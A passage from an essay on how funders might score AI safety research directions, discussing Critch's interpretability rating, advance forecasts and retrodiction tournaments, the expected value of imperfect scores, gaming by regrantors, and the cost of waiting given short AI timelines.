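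Scorers have to decide what counts as interpretability before they fill in the line for usable results. Critch mentions a narrow definition, on which a system is interpretable only if people can understand its reasoning without further engineering work. That would exclude most mechanistic interpretability, which analyzes the internals of networks that nobody designed to be readable. But his examples of valuable research include a 2018 article by Chris Olah and others that helped start mechanistic interpretability, so a broader definition that includes it is fairer to him.

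The line for use is hard to interpret because Critch forecast commercial demand but also wrote that he might become less excited about the area if all the work seemed to serve commercial or military goals. Widespread commercial use would therefore support his forecast but count against his score of 8. Public enthusiasm belongs on neither line. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of an AI company, argues that people can't stop AI's progress but can steer it. His choice of interpretability as the subject is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish that the research works.

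Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that many government demands on AI companies would be unjust or do little for existential safety. His example was rules that are lenient toward established companies and shut out their competitors. This bears on *R* because if interpretability makes bad rules as easy to enforce as good ones, it removes less risk than Critch supposed.

The sheet can help prevent a funder from misusing Critch's score of 8, though it can't show whether the score was right. Critch was writing about the value of additional work in 2020, and he forecast that the area would be much less neglected by 2030. A funder who takes the 8 as advice for 2027 is ignoring that forecast.

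### Forecasts of research results

Evidence about *Y* is much more useful when evaluators know how surprising a result was. Economists have begun to measure this surprise by asking people to predict a study's results before anyone knows them. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) summarise the case for collecting such forecasts in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, and two of them had made that case with Devin Pope in 2019. Readers can compare a result with what people expected, instead of deciding afterwards that they knew it already. Journals are reluctant to publish studies that find no effect, but such a finding becomes more interesting if experts expected a large effect. Researchers who can test only one of ten ideas can also use forecasts to choose the test that would teach them most.

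DellaVigna and colleagues tried this with 106 people, who made 772 predictions about three large experiments in Africa. In one, community workers in Mozambique would visit households with orphans and vulnerable children, partly to encourage HIV testing. The 73 people who forecast the effect on testing expected an average rise of 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.27. Because such averages were precise, DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that 15 to 30 forecasters would be enough for similar studies.

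With 20 forecasters who differed as much as these did, the average would have a standard error of about 0.04, but a precise average can still be wrong. If all of them overrated home visits, recruiting more people who shared that bias would only measure the mistake more precisely.

The response scale can also shift the average forecast. The forecasters who used a slider from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations predicted an average effect of 0.12, while those who used one from −1 to 1 predicted 0.21. Only one person moved the narrower slider to the top, so the difference wasn't simply due to it cutting off high answers. A funder who wants to compare forecasts for two projects should therefore use the same scale for both.

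A funder could collect forecasts before a company tests a safety method on its next AI model. Suppose a grant has paid for a tool that detects deception, and its supporters give it a 70% chance of passing the test while sceptics give it 20%. A pass would favour the supporters' view by 3.5 to 1, and a failure would favour the sceptics' view by about 2.7 to 1. Without the forecasts, sceptics could say after a pass that they had always expected the tool to pass an easy test, and supporters could say after a failure that the test had been unfair. The funder could also collect forecasts about proposals it rejected, in case somebody else funds them.

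AI could make forecasts of research proposals very cheap. A commenter on Chen's questions wrote that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting, so a funder might get forecasts for hundreds of proposals in a day. But models with similar training may share the same errors, and a funder might hesitate to rely on models to predict whether similar models are safe.

### Retrodiction tournaments

A retrodiction is a prediction about a past fact that the predictor doesn't yet know. It can be checked as soon as someone looks up the relevant record, whereas forecasters have to wait for a study to finish. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that historians already make retrodictions, often without noticing. For example, one historian concluded, without direct evidence, that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had stopped being an issue in 1940,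 as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Archives later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

Gill and colleagues suggest several ways to test such judgments. Historians could add explicit predictions to their articles, publish predictions before visiting an archive, or look for predictions in older books and check them against new evidence. They could also hold tournaments in which organisers would collect recently released documents, give participants some background, and ask them to predict what the documents show. The organisers would record each person's answer, reasons and confidence to learn which kinds of reasoning work best.

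AI companies and funders have plenty of records that could supply the questions.

| Sealed record | Possible question | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A company's internal safety tests | Did a method that worked on one model still work on its successor? | Whether the research gives usable results |
| A company's engineering records | In which month did the company first use the method in a product? | Whether developers use it in time |
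| A company's research plans from 2017 | Was a team with no ties to the safety community already planning to train language models on human ratings? | Who else would have done the work |
| A funder's rejected applications | Did the applicant finish the project within three years anyway? | What a grant changes |

The question about 2017 is close to what Habryka wanted to know when he and Christiano argued about RLHF. People on both sides could write down their answers before the company opened its files. Gill and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, in which opponents agree in advance which discoveries would count and how to judge them.

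A company could spoil such a tournament by offering only flattering records, so an outside body should draw the questions at random from the whole archive and exclude anyone who has worked with the files. A company could promise to release its test results after two or three years. Britain's National Archives keeps many government documents closed for 20 years before releasing them, which is too long for AI safety.

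The participants will probably not do very well. Gill and colleagues report that in forecasting tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s, which produced nearly 30,000 forecasts, experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than random guessing. Those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. We don't know whether this also holds for retrodictions, but if it does, a funder should be wary of advisers who derive every priority from a single threat model.

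Even an excellent participant would have shown skill only at predicting test results, adoption and what happens to rejected projects. A funder would still have to assume that people who predict these well can also judge what share of risk research removes.

### When a score is worth paying for

Suppose one of two research directions does twice as much good per dollar as the other, and a funder can't tell which. If the better one is worth 2 per dollar and the other 1, tossing a coin gives an average of 1.5. If a score picks the better direction with probability *p*, the expected value per dollar is

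*2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p*

A score that is right 60% of the time therefore raises the value from 1.5 to 1.6. One that is right 45% of the time lowers it to 1.45. That could happen if, for example, the score rewarded adoption and companies tended to adopt the less useful methods. The harm comes from trusting the score, because a funder who knew about the bias could do the opposite of what it recommended and get 1.55. A funder who doesn't know which of these two scores they have should use it only if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is the more accurate one.

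Scoring is cheap by comparison. Sempere estimated that his experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, scoring one past grant from each direction would cost at most $980. If the funder pays a cost *C* out of a budget *B*, the 60% score is worthwhile when

*1.6 × (B − C) > 1.5 × B*

which means when *C* is less than a sixteenth of *B*. The $980 is then worth spending for any budget above about $15,700. The full procedure, with evaluators who don't know the outcome and a second group, might cost ten times as much, and would still be worthwhile above about $157,000.

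Sempere guessed that funders associated with effective altruism make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and calculated that evaluating them all would take half to two full-time workers. He wouldn't rely on his quick method for important decisions, and instead recommends modelling how the grant is supposed to have its effect, which takes longer.

For most large funders, then, accuracy matters much more than cost, but it is very hard to measure. On average, it takes about 114 comparisons with known answers to get 10-to-1 evidence that a method is right 60% of the time rather than 50%. Nobody has even one such comparison for which research did more to prevent a catastrophe. Advance forecasts and retrodictions could supply hundreds of answers, but mainly about whether research works and who uses it.

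Comparing the score with a coin toss also overstates its value, because most funders already know something. Suppose a funder's own judgment is right 65% of the time and an independent score is right 60% of the time. When the two disagree, the funder is still more likely to be right, so the score has no value because it never changes the choice. With two independent 60% scores from separate groups of evaluators, the funder should switch whenever both scores disagree with them, and will then choose correctly about 67% of the time. That gain disappears if the two groups make all the same mistakes, so there is a strong reason to recruit a second group that thinks differently from the first.

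### Gaming, harm, relevance and time

People will aim at any score that decides their funding. The post *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that funders can keep pace with the field's growth by giving talented people money to hand out, and increasing their budgets if they make good grants. If funders judge those grants by early, visible success, these regrantors will learn to avoid theory and other slow work. They may also come to ignore possible harm, as people can under retroactive funding.

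A funder could reduce this problem by grading regrantors' forecasts instead of their results. Each regrantor would state the probability that a project achieves a certain result, and the funder would square the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a project a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it fails, whereas someone who gave it 90% scores 0.81. If the stated probability *p* is accurate, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for both a 10% project and a 90% project. Choosing a long shot over a near-certainty would therefore not worsen a regrantor's expected score. Regrantors would still have a reason to avoid projects with even odds, whose expected score is 0.25. The funder could remove that reason by having several people forecast the same projects and comparing them only with one another.

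Another objection is that public verdicts hurt people who took sensible risks, which is why Sempere kept most of his assessments of Long-Term Future Fund grants private. Historians have a similar worry, and Gill and colleagues reply that nobody should criticise scholars for honest mistakes, because historical interpretations develop partly through scholars' willingness to be wrong. That is less reassuring for a researcher who depends on the next grant than for a professor with a permanent post. A funder could publish sheets on its own decisions, showing the grade for what it knew at the time next to the result, and send verdicts on individual projects only to the people who ran them. Readers would have to take those private verdicts on trust, but an outside auditor could check a random sample.

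Past directions may also be a poor guide to new ones. Learning that a theory of ideal agents achieved less than people hoped in 2016 may not help a funder judge a lie detector in 2027. If a score is right 60% of the time about old directions, but is that accurate for only half of the new ones and no better than a coin flip for the rest, it is right 55% of the time about new directions. The most it can be worth then falls from one sixteenth of the budget to one thirty-first.

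Some historians raise this objection, and Gill and colleagues reply that nobody knows how far such lessons carry over until somebody tests it. A funder could test this by checking whether the evaluators who did best on grants from 2018 also did best on grants from 2022. Lessons about how people judge may last longer than lessons about particular research directions. For example, Christiano's schedule for training language models with human feedback was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. If a funder found that most of its old grants had run late by a similar factor, it could allow for similar delays even in a field that didn't exist when it made those grants.

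The most urgent objection is that the scores may arrive too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI will probably become a superhuman researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, scores that arrive in 2029 will be useless for most of the decisions that matter.

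The same calculation can include the cost of waiting. Suppose money loses 2% of its original value for each month a funder holds it. A score that is right 60% of the time is then worth waiting for only if it arrives within about three months. Funders can also keep making grants in the meantime and use the score for whatever money is left. The participants in Sempere's experiment needed only two or three hours each, so a small version of the procedure could be finished in weeks. The sheet should include a deadline for each direction to produce something usable, since the score a direction deserves may fall from 8 to 1 if it has two years left instead of twenty.

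Dated forecasts are especially valuable when things move this fast. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts from their model of AI progress less than three months before their update. Even the version with the fastest predicted progress gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. When an estimate from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, implied that speedup, they could see that their model had gone wrong and start looking for the reason. A funder could likewise write down today which test results, by next spring, would make it move money from one research direction to another.
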